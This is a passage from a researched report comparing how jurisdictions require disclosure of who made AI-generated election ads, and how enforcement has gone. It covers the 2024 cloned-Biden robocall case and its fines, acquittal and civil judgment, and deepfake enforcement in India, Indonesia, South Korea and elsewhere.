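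Washington State goes further. Washington Administrative Code's *Expenditures by agents and agents' subvendors* requires a campaign to disclose what its agency paid each supplier and how much the agency kept. One of its examples breaks down a $5,500 brochure into $1,200 for a graphics firm, $3,000 for a printer, $800 for a mailing house and $500 for the consultant. The state sets no separate threshold for suppliers. Its general threshold for reporting campaign spending is $200, according to Washington State Register's *WSR 26-01-209* (2026). Under guidance from the state regulator, Public Disclosure Commission's *Expenditures That Require Additional Disclosure*, campaigns should enter each supplier and describe its work.

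Since June 2024, Washington has also had a reporting rule specifically for AI. The Public Disclosure Commission's *WSR 24-12-019* (2024) covers any campaign spending on ads that use synthetic media. The campaign must report which vendor provided the software, which company sold the advertising, and any audience targeting, so the model provider becomes part of the public record. Unlike California's rule, Washington's also covers clips that an agency makes in-house.

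Washington's rule applies only to synthetic media, which it defines as realistic false depictions of real people, so a campaign need not report a script that a chatbot wrote. A studio that downloads an open-source model may have no vendor to name. The campaign can report only what it knows, although the rule gives it a reason to ask its agency, as India's record-keeping rule does.

Washington also lets the public inspect suppliers' records. Firms that sell political advertising services, including printers and mailing houses, must keep a copy of each ad and a record of who paid, how much, and what work the firm did. They must update the record within 24 hours of an ad appearing and keep it for five years. A firm that answers a request electronically has at most two business days to do so. Digital platforms must also record any AI tools they provided to make synthetic media for the ad. In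 the EU, only listed groups can ask for a provider's records, and the provider may take a month to respond.

Neither state's reporting rules apply to candidates for Congress or the presidency. A studio that made one clip about a candidate for governor and another about a candidate for the U.S. Senate would appear in a state report for the first clip but would not appear anywhere for the second.

### Why a leaflet names its printer

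British law requires printed election material to carry the name and address of its printer. It must also identify the *promoter*, meaning the person who causes it to be published, and anyone on whose behalf the promoter acts. Parliament made printers put their names on their work in 1799, when it feared sedition, and imposed a similar duty for election posters in 1883.

The Elections Act 2022 extended imprints to digital material from November 2023. A digital imprint must identify the promoter and the person on whose behalf the promoter publishes the material. It does not have to mention AI, or name the agency that made the ad unless the agency is itself the promoter. Paid political ads need an imprint regardless of who places them. Unpaid posts need one if they come from, or on behalf of, a party, a candidate, an office-holder or a registered campaigner.

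India's rule on printers is stricter. Section 127A of the Representation of the People Act 1951 forbids anyone to print or publish an election pamphlet or poster without the names and addresses of the printer and publisher on its face. Before printing, the printer must get a signed declaration of the publisher's identity, attested by two people who know the publisher. The printer must then send the declaration and a copy of the pamphlet or poster to election officials. Breaking the rule is punishable by up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 2,000 rupees, or both.

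Lawmakers put the duty on printers for practical reasons. An anonymous leaflet gives an investigator no leads, but a printer has premises, machines and an order book. Few people owned a press, so the duty covered nearly all the leaflets in circulation. Section 127A in effect makes the printer check the customer's identity. Nobody holds a similar position in the production of a deepfake, which a freelancer can make on a laptop in an afternoon. Lawmakers have tended to assume that a platform can trace whoever opened the account.

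The comparison between printer and studio is also inexact, because the studio's work is more like that of a copywriter, designer or photographer, and British law has never required a leaflet to name any of them. The platform is most like a printer, since it copies and delivers a finished file, but people know which platform they are using without an imprint.

There is a stronger case for naming the studio that made an ad than for naming its printer, because showing a rival saying an invented quotation makes it more believable and setting it in type does not. A small studio's name would mean little to most viewers, and publishing it could expose a freelancer to abuse, but it would be very useful to a rival's lawyer or a regulator. It therefore makes sense to record the name in a public spending report or a regulator's file, and to put only the sponsor's name and an AI label on the ad. After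 *Riley*, the ruling on professional fundraisers, such a filing would also be more likely to survive in American courts than a rule requiring the ad to name the studio.

India has come closest to treating the maker of AI content as it treats a printer. The Election Commission's October 2025 advisory requires the maker to be named, but it puts that duty on the party rather than the maker, and it has no equivalent of the printer's signed declaration.

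### Names and dates inside the file

Utah and Colorado try to keep a record of an ad's origin and edits in the file itself. Utah Code requires "tamper-evident" provenance data in online campaign ads that contain synthetic media. The data must disclose the original author and creator, everyone who later edited the content, and any use of generative AI. As written, this is the fullest vendor disclosure anywhere, since it would identify the studio and any agency that edited the clip. Anyone who omits the data faces the same modest civil penalty as someone who omits the AI label.

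According to MultiState, Colorado requires the metadata of a covered deepfake to include the AI disclosure itself, the identity of the tool, and the date and time of creation. That metadata would lead an investigator to the model but not necessarily to the studio, while the reverse is true of Utah's data.

Utah requires the data to follow an open industry standard. The best known is Content Credentials, which a coalition of technology and media companies maintains. Software that supports it attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file, and later edits in compatible software add entries to that record. If someone alters the record or the picture without signing again, a checking tool will report that the signature no longer matches.

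The signature has two weaknesses as a form of vendor disclosure. It makes later changes to the record detectable, but it does not ensure that the entries are true. Also, the automatic record from a commercial video model is usually signed in the provider's name, so it identifies the provider and the use of AI but not the customer. Someone at the studio would have to add the studio's name, and nobody checks that entry.

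The other weakness is that anyone can remove the record. A screen recording of a clip is a new file without the old data. Many editing programs drop the record on export, and social platforms usually convert uploaded videos into their own formats, which can also remove it. Tamper-evidence doesn't help once the record is gone, because almost all other videos online lack one too.

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a deepfake with OpenAI's video model Sora, which attaches provenance data called Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. The other seven showed viewers no sign of the provenance data. This was one test of one video, and platforms change their systems often, but it suggests that voters might learn little from Utah's provenance data.

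Some providers also hide a watermark in the picture or sound, which tends to survive conversion better than metadata does. But a watermark holds very little information, so it can show which company's model made the clip without identifying the studio that ordered it.

Provenance data could still be useful as evidence. If the law required campaigns to keep the original file and give it to a regulator on request, any changes platforms made to their copies would not matter. Neither Utah's rule nor Colorado's requires this, since both apply to the published communication.

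### Following the $50,000 and the $8,000

Suppose first that the rival in the example is running for the US Senate. The party's federal report lists the agency, the $50,000, the date and a purpose such as "media". It does not list the studio or what the agency did with the other $42,000. A national party committee reports monthly for most of an election year and files another report 12 days before the general election, so a payment in the last weeks of the campaign may become public only after the vote. If the clip is an independent expenditure, meaning the party did not coordinate it with its candidate, the party must report it within 24 hours during the final 20 days, but the report still lists the agency as the payee.

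If the rival is running for governor of California, the party's report shows the same $50,000 and a separate entry for the studio's $8,000, which is already included in the $50,000. The studio must tell the agency about any supplier that it paid $500 or more for reportable work. The studio's subscription to the video model would probably never appear in the report. A journalist who reads the report learns that a studio worked on the ad, but not that AI made it, unless the studio's name reveals it.

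In Britain, the digital imprint on the clip should identify the party, but the payment becomes public only months after the vote, through the party's spending return. For a general election, the return covers roughly the year before the vote. It is due three months after the vote, or six months if the party spent more than £250,000. The return would list the payment to the agency as advertising and, because the sum is over £200, include the invoice. The Electoral Commission then publishes the return. The studio would appear only if the agency chose to mention it on the invoice. In 2018 the Commission asked for a law requiring digital suppliers to provide more detailed invoices, which would help identify the studio if the details included subcontractors.

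If the party also prints a still from the clip on a leaflet, British rules require the leaflet to name the company that printed it, but not the studio that invented the scene.

A race for governor of Washington would leave the clearest public record. The party would report the agency, the studio, the agency's share and the vendor of the video software. According to the Public Disclosure Commission's *Getting started*, campaigns in a general election file reports 21 and 7 days before the vote, so a journalist could read the entry in time to write about it. A payment for the clip in the last week would miss those reports, although some ads require a special report within 24 hours of appearing.

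| Place and rule | Who appears | Who can see it | When | Does AI use appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal spending reports | The agency; its suppliers only if it is a conduit or an extension of the committee | Anyone | Periodic reports; within 24 hours for late independent spending | No |
| California spending reports | The agency and suppliers it paid $500 or more | Anyone | Periodic reports before and after the vote | No |
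| Washington State spending reports | The agency, its suppliers and the vendor of the AI software | Anyone | 21 and 7 days before the vote, and afterwards | Yes, for synthetic media |
| Utah provenance data | The author and later editors | Anyone with an intact file | On publication | Yes |
| Colorado metadata | The AI tool, with date and time | Anyone with an intact file | On publication | Yes |
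| British printed imprint | The printer, the promoter and the person on whose behalf the promoter acts | Readers | On publication | No |
| British digital imprint | The promoter and the person on whose behalf the promoter acts | Viewers | On publication | No |
| British party spending return | The agency | Anyone | Three to six months after the vote | No |
| Indian pamphlets, section 127A | The printer and publisher | Readers; officials also receive a declaration | On publication | No |
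| Indian AI advisory, 2025 | The entity responsible for generating the content | Viewers, or anyone who checks the metadata | On publication | Yes |
| EU political advertising rules | The sponsor in public notices; suppliers in private records | Viewers see the notices; authorities and listed groups can request the records | On publication; on request | No; the AI Act requires a separate label |

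## What happens when a consultant acts without the client's knowledge?

A spending report can show that a campaign paid a consultant, but not whether the campaign ordered everything the consultant did. In December 2023 and January 2024, Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination, paid the consultant Steve Kramer $259,946. On 21 January, two days before the New Hampshire primary, Kramer arranged for thousands of the state's voters to receive a recorded message in a cloned Biden voice urging them not to vote. He has admitted this and says Phillips's campaign did not know. Federal regulators, state prosecutors and a group of voters have pursued the people behind the calls, with very different results.

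### From the script to the telephone

According to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), Phillips had hired Kramer to help him get on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, although the campaign's spending reports pointed to get-out-the-vote work.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the calls from subpoenaed emails and an interview with Kramer. Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. On Saturday 20 January he emailed it to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter sent back two recordings little more than an hour later, and Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. Carpenter told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1.

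Carpenter had read the message but was mistaken about who wanted it. He had already cloned Senator Lindsey Graham's voice for Kramer, apparently for telephone polls, and he believed the politicians' campaigns had authorised the work. Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah report in *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center* that he assumed Kramer worked for Biden. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying.

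Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters, the hours to call and the caller ID number to display. The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence that told people to ring Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. It then placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of an affiliated company, Life Corporation. Life passed some of them to Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put them on the public telephone network. Lingo counted 3,978 of these calls, according to CyberScoop. Sullivan learned of the scheme when strangers began ringing her at dinner.

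Kramer's conduct fits badly with his claim that he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. When the news broke, he texted Carpenter a link to a story about it with the word "Shhhhhhh", and Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Kramer went public only after Carpenter had talked to reporters, although Kramer says he had always planned to come forward after the South Carolina primary.

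### Which tool made the voice

Carpenter used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service. The first evidence came from the security company Pindrop, whose chief executive published it in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Pindrop compared the audio with the output of 122 speech generators and estimated a 99% likelihood that ElevenLabs, "or a TTS system using similar components", had produced it. ElevenLabs' own detector gave 84%. These figures were not conclusive on their own, because a rival product might share the components. Carpenter settled the question a month later by showing reporters what he said was the original file and a notice from ElevenLabs closing his account for "unusual activity".

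Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reported the suspension within a week of the calls, citing a person familiar with the matter. The company's terms already forbade using someone's voice without permission. The suspension applied to Carpenter, who held the account, but not to Kramer, who could have immediately hired someone else.

### A $6 million fine for the phone number

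The FCC, which regulates telephone companies as well as broadcasters, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The Act makes it illegal to cause a caller-ID service to display misleading information with intent to defraud or cause harm. Kramer's offence was using Sullivan's number. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of his intent and as a reason for a heavier penalty, but he would have been just as guilty had he used a human impersonator. Because the Act prohibits causing the misleading display, he was liable even though he had dialled nothing himself.

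The FCC checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each and doubled it because the conduct was serious. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC did not use the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls. The FCC did not confirm that this law covers AI-generated voices until 8 February 2024, more than two weeks after the calls.

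There is no sign that the government has collected the money. Kramer never answered the FCC's notice, and in June 2025 he told the Associated Press that he would not pay. *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer in December 2025, reported that he was still refusing.

A Supreme Court ruling of 4 June 2026 makes Kramer's refusal to pay easier to understand. In *FCC v. AT&T*, the Court held 8–1 that the FCC may issue forfeiture orders without a jury, but only because the orders do not themselves oblige anyone to pay. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that the duty to pay arises only after the government has sued and a jury has heard the case afresh. The FCC can refer the unpaid fine to the Justice Department for such a suit, but Kramer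 does not have to pay until the department sues and wins. His defence would be weak, since he told investigators that he chose Sullivan's number deliberately.

### Lingo's $1 million

American carriers must attach a digital signature to each internet-based call, grading how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo gave the deepfake Biden calls the top grade, A, which means that the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number, but Lingo had not verified that right. Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024) explains that Lingo relied on assurances from Life, its customer for 16 years, and on earlier research into the company. Nothing in the settlement indicates that Lingo knew the content of the calls.

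The FCC first proposed a fine of $2 million. Lingo objected that the FCC was inventing rules after the event. One commissioner gave it some support, writing in a published statement that relying on a customer's one-page form was not unreasonable when the FCC had never required more. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, payable in four instalments, and promised to check its customers and their numbers more carefully.

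The settlement may have changed how Lingo signed calls more than which calls it carried. In April 2025 the State AG Task Force, a group of state attorneys general, wrote in its *2nd NOTICE Letter to Lingo* (2025) that the company was still carrying significant volumes of illegal or suspicious robocalls. A monitoring service had identified 120 in six months. Lingo had given all of them grade C, the lowest, which meant it was no longer vouching for the callers.

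### The acquittal

In May 2024, New Hampshire charged Kramer with impersonating a candidate and with felony voter suppression, which means using misleading information to deter people from voting. By his trial in June 2025, he faced 11 counts of each. Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison.

Kramer did not deny ordering the calls. According to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, he called them his "one good deed this year", and his lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply to the primary. They said it was an unsanctioned straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had stripped New Hampshire of its early place in the calendar. Against the impersonation charges, they argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Prosecutors had tried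 to keep the straw-poll argument out of the trial, according to iNFOnews' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*. The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts.

Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody knows which argument persuaded them. The first argument would not help in an ordinary election, but the second could cause trouble again, because a cloned voice is convincing when the speaker doesn't need to say who he is.

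### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo in March 2024, but not Phillips, Carpenter or ElevenLabs. They relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, the federal robocall law, and two New Hampshire laws that require recorded political messages to say who is paying and forbid callers to misrepresent where a campaign call comes from. All three voters had recognised that the call was fake and voted anyway. Judge Steven McAuliffe held that they could still sue, because even a clumsy attempt to suppress their votes was enough.

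Voice Broadcasting and Life asked Judge McAuliffe to dismiss the case, arguing that Kramer alone was responsible for the message. He refused in US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). He reasoned that the sentence Voice Broadcasting had added strongly implied that it knew what the recording contained. Even a company that did not legally "initiate" the calls could be liable if it was deeply involved in them or knowingly let a client use its system for unlawful ones. McAuliffe was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible, and the companies settled before the plaintiffs had to prove them. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement in March 2025. In May, Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), under which each side paid its own costs.

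Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable on all four claims and recommended $7,500 for each voter: $500 under federal law and $2,000 under state laws, with the total tripled because he had acted deliberately. His acquittal did not prevent this, because a civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge. In November 2025 the court entered judgment for those sums, $22,500 in total, and barred Kramer from similar schemes nationwide. He said he would defy the order, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

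The judgment has limited value as a precedent because nobody argued Kramer's side and the court assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act. Federal courts disagree on that point.

### Who paid, and why the carrier was easiest to reach

| Link | Part in the calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips's campaign | Employed Kramer for other work; denies knowledge | No fine, charge or lawsuit over the calls |
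| Kramer | Wrote the script, chose the number, ordered the calls | $6 million fine, unpaid; acquitted; owes three voters $22,500 and refuses to pay |
| Carpenter | Made the recording | Lost his ElevenLabs account |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice tool | No penalty in any of these proceedings |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls; added the opt-out sentence | Consent judgment |
| Lingo | Carried some of the calls and vouched for the number | Agreed to pay $1 million |

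Kramer was most to blame, but the government has collected nothing from him. Lingo, which may not have known that the recording existed, agreed to pay within seven months. Investigators could find Lingo quickly because telephone companies keep records of each call's route, and an industry group uses them to trace illegal calls. Lingo also had its own duty to check calls before signing them, so the FCC had to show only that it had failed to do so, not that it intended harm or was responsible for Kramer's actions.

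The FCC also had leverage over Lingo that it lacked over Kramer. On 6 February 2024, 16 days after the calls, it told all American carriers that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. A telephone company cannot survive long if other carriers won't connect its calls. Kramer held no licence and needed only his suppliers' networks.

Regulators punished Lingo, a telephone carrier, over a deepfake because it was sent by phone. The deepfake in the running example would not pass through a carrier like Lingo. American social media platforms have no general duty to verify who is behind an upload, and Section 230 largely shields them from liability.

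### When a client answers for a contractor

The law that decides whether one person answers for another's acts is called agency law, and it applies to any agent, not just to advertising agencies. McAuliffe's order, drawing on an earlier FCC ruling about telemarketers, lists three ways in which a client can be liable for calls that someone else makes. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, defines them roughly as follows:

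- *Actual authority*: the contractor reasonably believes, from what the client has said or done, that the client wants the act. This includes steps needed to achieve what the client asked for.
- *Apparent authority*: an outsider reasonably believes that the client authorised the act, because of something the client said or did.
- *Ratification*: the client adopts the act afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping the benefit of it.

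On the known facts, none of these connects Phillips to the calls. The work of collecting signatures in New York and Pennsylvania did not include telling people in New Hampshire to stay at home. Voters had no reason to think Phillips had authorised the message, because it appeared to come from Biden's side. Apparent authority will usually be absent when a deepfake hides its origin. Phillips also denounced the calls as soon as reporters identified Kramer, so he did not ratify them.

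An employer may be liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs, even if they disobey instructions. Clients do not normally bear this responsibility for independent contractors, whose working methods they don't control. Employing the consultant might not have changed the result here, since an employee who runs a private project in another state is probably not acting in the course of the job.

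These conclusions depend on Phillips's campaign having told the truth, which no court has tested. The evidence is the campaign's denial, Kramer's statement that he acted alone, and the absence of any document to the contrary. NBC News saw nothing to suggest that the campaign had directed him. Kramer's word deserves some weight, because he could have shared the blame with the campaign if it had given the order.

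The October 2025 report found Kramer liable under the same law, as a client, for the calls that Voice Broadcasting and Life placed, because he had emailed Voice Broadcasting instructions on whom to call, when, with what recording and from what number. No comparable instructions from Phillips are known.

Kramer also did authorised work for Phillips, whose campaign told NBC News that its contract with him included producing and distributing a robocall in Phillips's own voice. If that call had broken a rule, for instance by leaving out who had paid for it, the campaign could not have said that Kramer was acting on his own. A sponsor's knowledge is even easier to prove when the sponsor publishes the content itself, as Senate Republicans did with their fake Schumer video.

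The running example is much closer to that second call than to the Biden one, because the party asked for an online attack and approved the words. The agency could argue that a realistic clip was an ordinary way to carry out the order, and the party would reply that it had approved a script, not an impersonation. That reply may help under deepfake statutes like Minnesota's, but it is weak against a defamation claim because the script contained the false confession.

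Suppose instead that the party had asked only for "something on taxes" and the agency had invented the confession. The party would have a good defence until it saw the clip. If it then shared the clip, or let the agency keep running it in the party's name, it could ratify what the agency had done. Under the *Restatement*, people who ratify without knowing the important facts are not bound unless they knew they were missing those facts. A party that knows it never asked whether the rival said the words may therefore lose that protection.

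## How well were the rules enforced in 2024 and in later elections?

Investigators traced the fake Biden call to the man who ordered it, but that rarely happens. In most elections since 2024, authorities have had clips taken down and sometimes pursued the people who shared them, while the party or agency behind the clip has usually faced no penalty. Several rules also came too late for the elections they were meant to protect.

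### India's $50 million

Most accounts say that India's parties spent about $50 million on AI-generated material in the 2024 general election, but the figure traces back to a forecast. Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, estimated while voting was still going on that parties would spend that much that year, and named no source. After the count, Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* described it as money that parties had spent on "authorized AI-generated content". Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections*, repeated the figure and compared it with total election spending of $16 billion, which would make AI about 0.3% of the total. Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, more carefully called the sum "projected". Party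 accounts or agency invoices would be much better evidence.

Industry figures allow a rough check on whether parties spent $50 million. Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP member in Rajasthan, spent $24,000 on personalised AI videos and phone calls to reach 1.2 million people, or two cents a person, according to Dhanuraj and colleagues. Divyendra Singh Jadoun's studio took in $55,000 from five campaigns, so parties would have needed about 900 studios with the same income to spend $50 million. In *Artificial Intelligence has a starring role in India’s 18th General Elections*, Majumdar (2024) estimated that about 40 campaigns had used generative AI by then.

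Automated calls might explain part of the difference. According to a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, the market for "sanctioned deepfakes" was worth $60 million, and there were more than 50 million calls in cloned voices in the two months before voting. But at Rathore's price, 50 million calls would cost only about $1 million. The true total could be well below $50 million.

### What Indian parties ordered, and what officials did

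Parties posted much of the material on their own accounts to support their own side. In February 2024 the AIADMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, posted a message in the cloned voice of its former leader J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. Workers for the Aam Aadmi Party released two messages in the voice of Arvind Kejriwal, Delhi's chief minister, while he was in jail. Dhanuraj and colleagues list seven cases and note an AI label only on Kejriwal's. Leaving out labels broke no Election Commission rule at the time, because the Commission did not ask parties to label AI content until January 2025.

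Even the maker of a flattering clip may not know that he is working on a campaign. Senthil Nayagam made an AI video of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018. He told Shukla that the film industry had ordered it for a book launch that was meant to be private, but that it "became viral and political".

In February 2024, fifteen organisations and more than 200 individuals signed an open letter asking political parties to promise publicly not to create deceptive synthetic media. Waghre reports that no party made this promise.

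Voting ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June. The Election Commission sent its first warning about deepfakes on 6 May, 17 days after voting began and 51 days after the campaign code took effect. Deccan Herald's *Remove fake content within 3 hours, EC tells political parties* reported that by then, deepfakes of the home minister Amit Shah, the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi and two film stars had been taken down and criminal complaints had followed. Shukla links the warning to the doctored Shah video, which misrepresented his views on affirmative action. Police arrested two people over the video, one from Congress and one from the Aam Aadmi Party.

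The official figures do not show how many deepfake cases there were. *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (Election Commission of India, 2024), dated eight days after the warning, counts about 425 major complaints from parties and candidates, of which officials had dealt with 400. Congress had filed about 170, the BJP 95 and others 160. Citizens had filed another 422,432, mostly through a phone app, and officials had acted on 99.9% of them. The report has no category for deepfakes and does not mention the new warning. Its closest entry concerns "morphed images" of Congress leaders on an Instagram account called Bol Himachal. The Commission ordered a police report against the account and the removal of the posts. The entry does not identify who, if anyone, paid for the images.

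The number of deepfakes may have been small. According to Waghre, the fact-checkers AltNews and BOOM found that synthetic media was not a significant share of the false claims they debunked during the general election. But much of the content circulated in private WhatsApp groups, where fact-checkers could have missed it.

### Indonesia's avatars and South Korea's count

Indonesia's election rules did not address synthetic media when the country voted on 14 February 2024. Prabowo Subianto, a former general with a disputed human rights record, campaigned with a chubby, smiling cartoon of himself that his team had made with generative AI, and he won. Golkar, a party in Prabowo's coalition, used AI to recreate Suharto, the authoritarian president who died in 2008. In January the party's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted a video in which the recreated Suharto asked people to vote for Golkar's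 candidates.

A senior party official posted the Suharto video himself, so nobody needed to investigate who was behind it, but officials had no rule to apply to it. In January 2025, almost eleven months after the vote, Indonesia's Constitutional Court barred candidates from using AI to manipulate their own campaign images excessively. That ruling fits Prabowo's cartoon better than the Suharto video, because Suharto was not a candidate.

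South Korea's ban on realistic election deepfakes took effect on 29 January 2024, ten weeks before the parliamentary election of 10 April. The National Election Commission had staff looking for violations, and it found 388 posts that broke the rules. The count passed 10,000 in the presidential election of June 2025. Posts that broke the rules were usually deleted.

These are the most useful official figures in any of the countries covered here, but they count posts, not people. One person can upload dozens, and the totals do not show how many makers were charged or whether any of them worked for an agency. The ban also covers flattering clips that voters make of their favourite candidate, so a large part of the total may have nothing to do with hired work. The rise from 388 to more than 10,000 does not measure how much enforcement improved, because the tools also became cheaper and easier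 to use in the meantime. The figures do show that a regulator can find and remove large numbers of deepfakes during a campaign if the law gives it a simple test that does not depend on who ordered them.

### The United States in 2024

There was little paid AI-generated advertising for American state laws to regulate in 2024. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. The two best-known fakes of that campaign, the Biden robocall and Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, were not the kind of ads that such trackers record.

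In 2024, the courts spent more effort deciding whether election deepfake laws were valid than applying them. New Hampshire prosecuted Steve Kramer over the robocall under older laws on impersonation and voter suppression. California's AB 2839 took effect on 17 September 2024, and Judge Mendez suspended most of it on 2 October, so it was fully in force for about two weeks. Minnesota's ban stayed in force, but its best-known test that year was Kohls's lawsuit against it.

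### Why the people behind the clips escaped

India's Election Commission had months of warning. Late in 2023 a consultant in Telangana told Outlook Business about using a deepfake against an opponent, and in Al Jazeera's *Deepfake democracy*, published in February 2024, another described a system for spreading deepfakes. Rules issued then would have covered the entire general election campaign. The delay mattered less than in Indonesia, because older Indian laws on forgery and false statements already applied, but the duty to remove a deepfake within three hours did not exist for the first two phases of voting.

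Complaints also tended to target whoever posted a fake rather than whoever made or commissioned it. Shortly before voting began, millions of people watched fake videos of the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi. Majumdar writes that Congress released both. Waghre describes a narrower role, in which a party representative amplified a fake of a film actor praising the party. The actors went to the police about the accounts that had released and shared the clips. Those accounts were visible, but the maker and any client were not. The Commission's warning did not help either, because it addressed only parties.

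Ordinary users are even easier to find. *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election* (Zaffar and Abdulla, 2024) reports that police in Tamil Nadu arrested a young man in January 2024 for sharing a satirical AI video about a former chief minister. In May, Kolkata police threatened people who shared an AI video of West Bengal's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, dancing, while Modi called a similar clip of himself a "delight". Neither police action was against an agency or consultancy.

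The consultant who spoke to Al Jazeera, who had run six campaigns in the 2023 state elections for both the BJP and Congress, described how to keep that trade out of investigators' reach. In Rajasthan, the team used construction labourers' phone numbers to run the WhatsApp network that mainly spread the deepfakes. An investigator who traced a clip would have found a labourer, and would then have needed evidence linking the labourer to the consultant and the consultant to a candidate. Indian courts require proof of a candidate's consent to a standard close to that of a criminal case. The consultant also described forged phone recordings in which candidates seemed to arrange illegal cash or threaten voters, and said that one had targeted the consultant's own candidate. The account is anonymous and the speaker may have been showing off, but the method is cheap and plausible.

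A regulator's lack of power is the usual explanation for the remaining cases. It holds for the US Federal Election Commission, which lacked a quorum throughout the midterm campaign, but is less convincing for India. On the eve of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, between 10:58 and 11:04 pm, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked recordings tying a rival politician to a scam. Waghre cites analyses by BOOM and Logically Facts that found at least three of the clips to be AI-generated. India's Election Commission already had a rule in force that applied to parties, and the BJP had posted the clips under its own name. Waghre found no public sign that the Commission acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.

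The Commission cannot fine a party, but its own report from the 2024 general election describes other measures. It barred the president of the Telangana party BRS from campaigning for 48 hours over statements at a press conference. It also had a post removed from a BJP account in Karnataka, and a police case was opened. It could have taken similar steps against the Maharashtra posts, or at least had them removed. Waghre, who used to run a digital rights group, questions whether the Commission is willing to act in a non-partisan way. The Commission may have been unable to settle overnight whether the clips were genuine, but that does not explain its inaction over the following fourteen months.

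Even a successful case can end too late to affect the election. Evandro Leitão shared his video of celebrity endorsements during the 2024 campaign for mayor of Fortaleza, which he won. Brazil's top electoral court upheld his fine in 2026, when he had been in office for more than a year. Removal can also come too late. A consultant told Outlook Business that WhatsApp groups are the intended target, and that a deepfake has already gone through hundreds of them by the time anyone reports it on a public platform and has it taken down.

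### Has India improved since?

The quickest result in 2025 came from a court. In September, Congress's Bihar branch posted an AI video in which Modi's late mother scolded him. About a week later, the Patna High Court ordered the party to take it down, well before Bihar voted in November. The party had posted the video from its own account, so nobody had to prove who had commissioned it, which is usually the difficult part.

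Compliance with the January 2025 labelling rule was poor. Waghre reports that official BJP accounts, especially the Assam and Delhi branches, repeatedly posted AI material that year that demonised Muslims and Congress leaders, and that few if any of the posts followed the rule. He found that other parties had used synthetic media against Modi and the BJP, though in less divisive ways. The two 2025 advisories did not directly mention the Maharashtra recordings, although these were the obvious case to learn from.

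Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry voted in the spring of 2026 under the fuller October 2025 advisory. Voters and journalists can check whether a party labelled a clip and whether the caption or metadata names the entity that generated it, but only the Commission can ask for the party's internal records. Parties labelled content poorly in 2025, so there is little reason to expect that they keep those records carefully.

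### The first European votes and Brazil's October election

Ireland elected a president on 24 October 2025, two weeks after most of the EU regulation on political advertising began to apply and within the grace period that Ireland had given firms. Days before the vote, a fake news report on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn. She complained to the electoral commission, Meta removed the video, and she won. The regulation was of little use to her because it imposes duties on people who buy and sell political advertising, and nobody had shown that anyone bought this clip.

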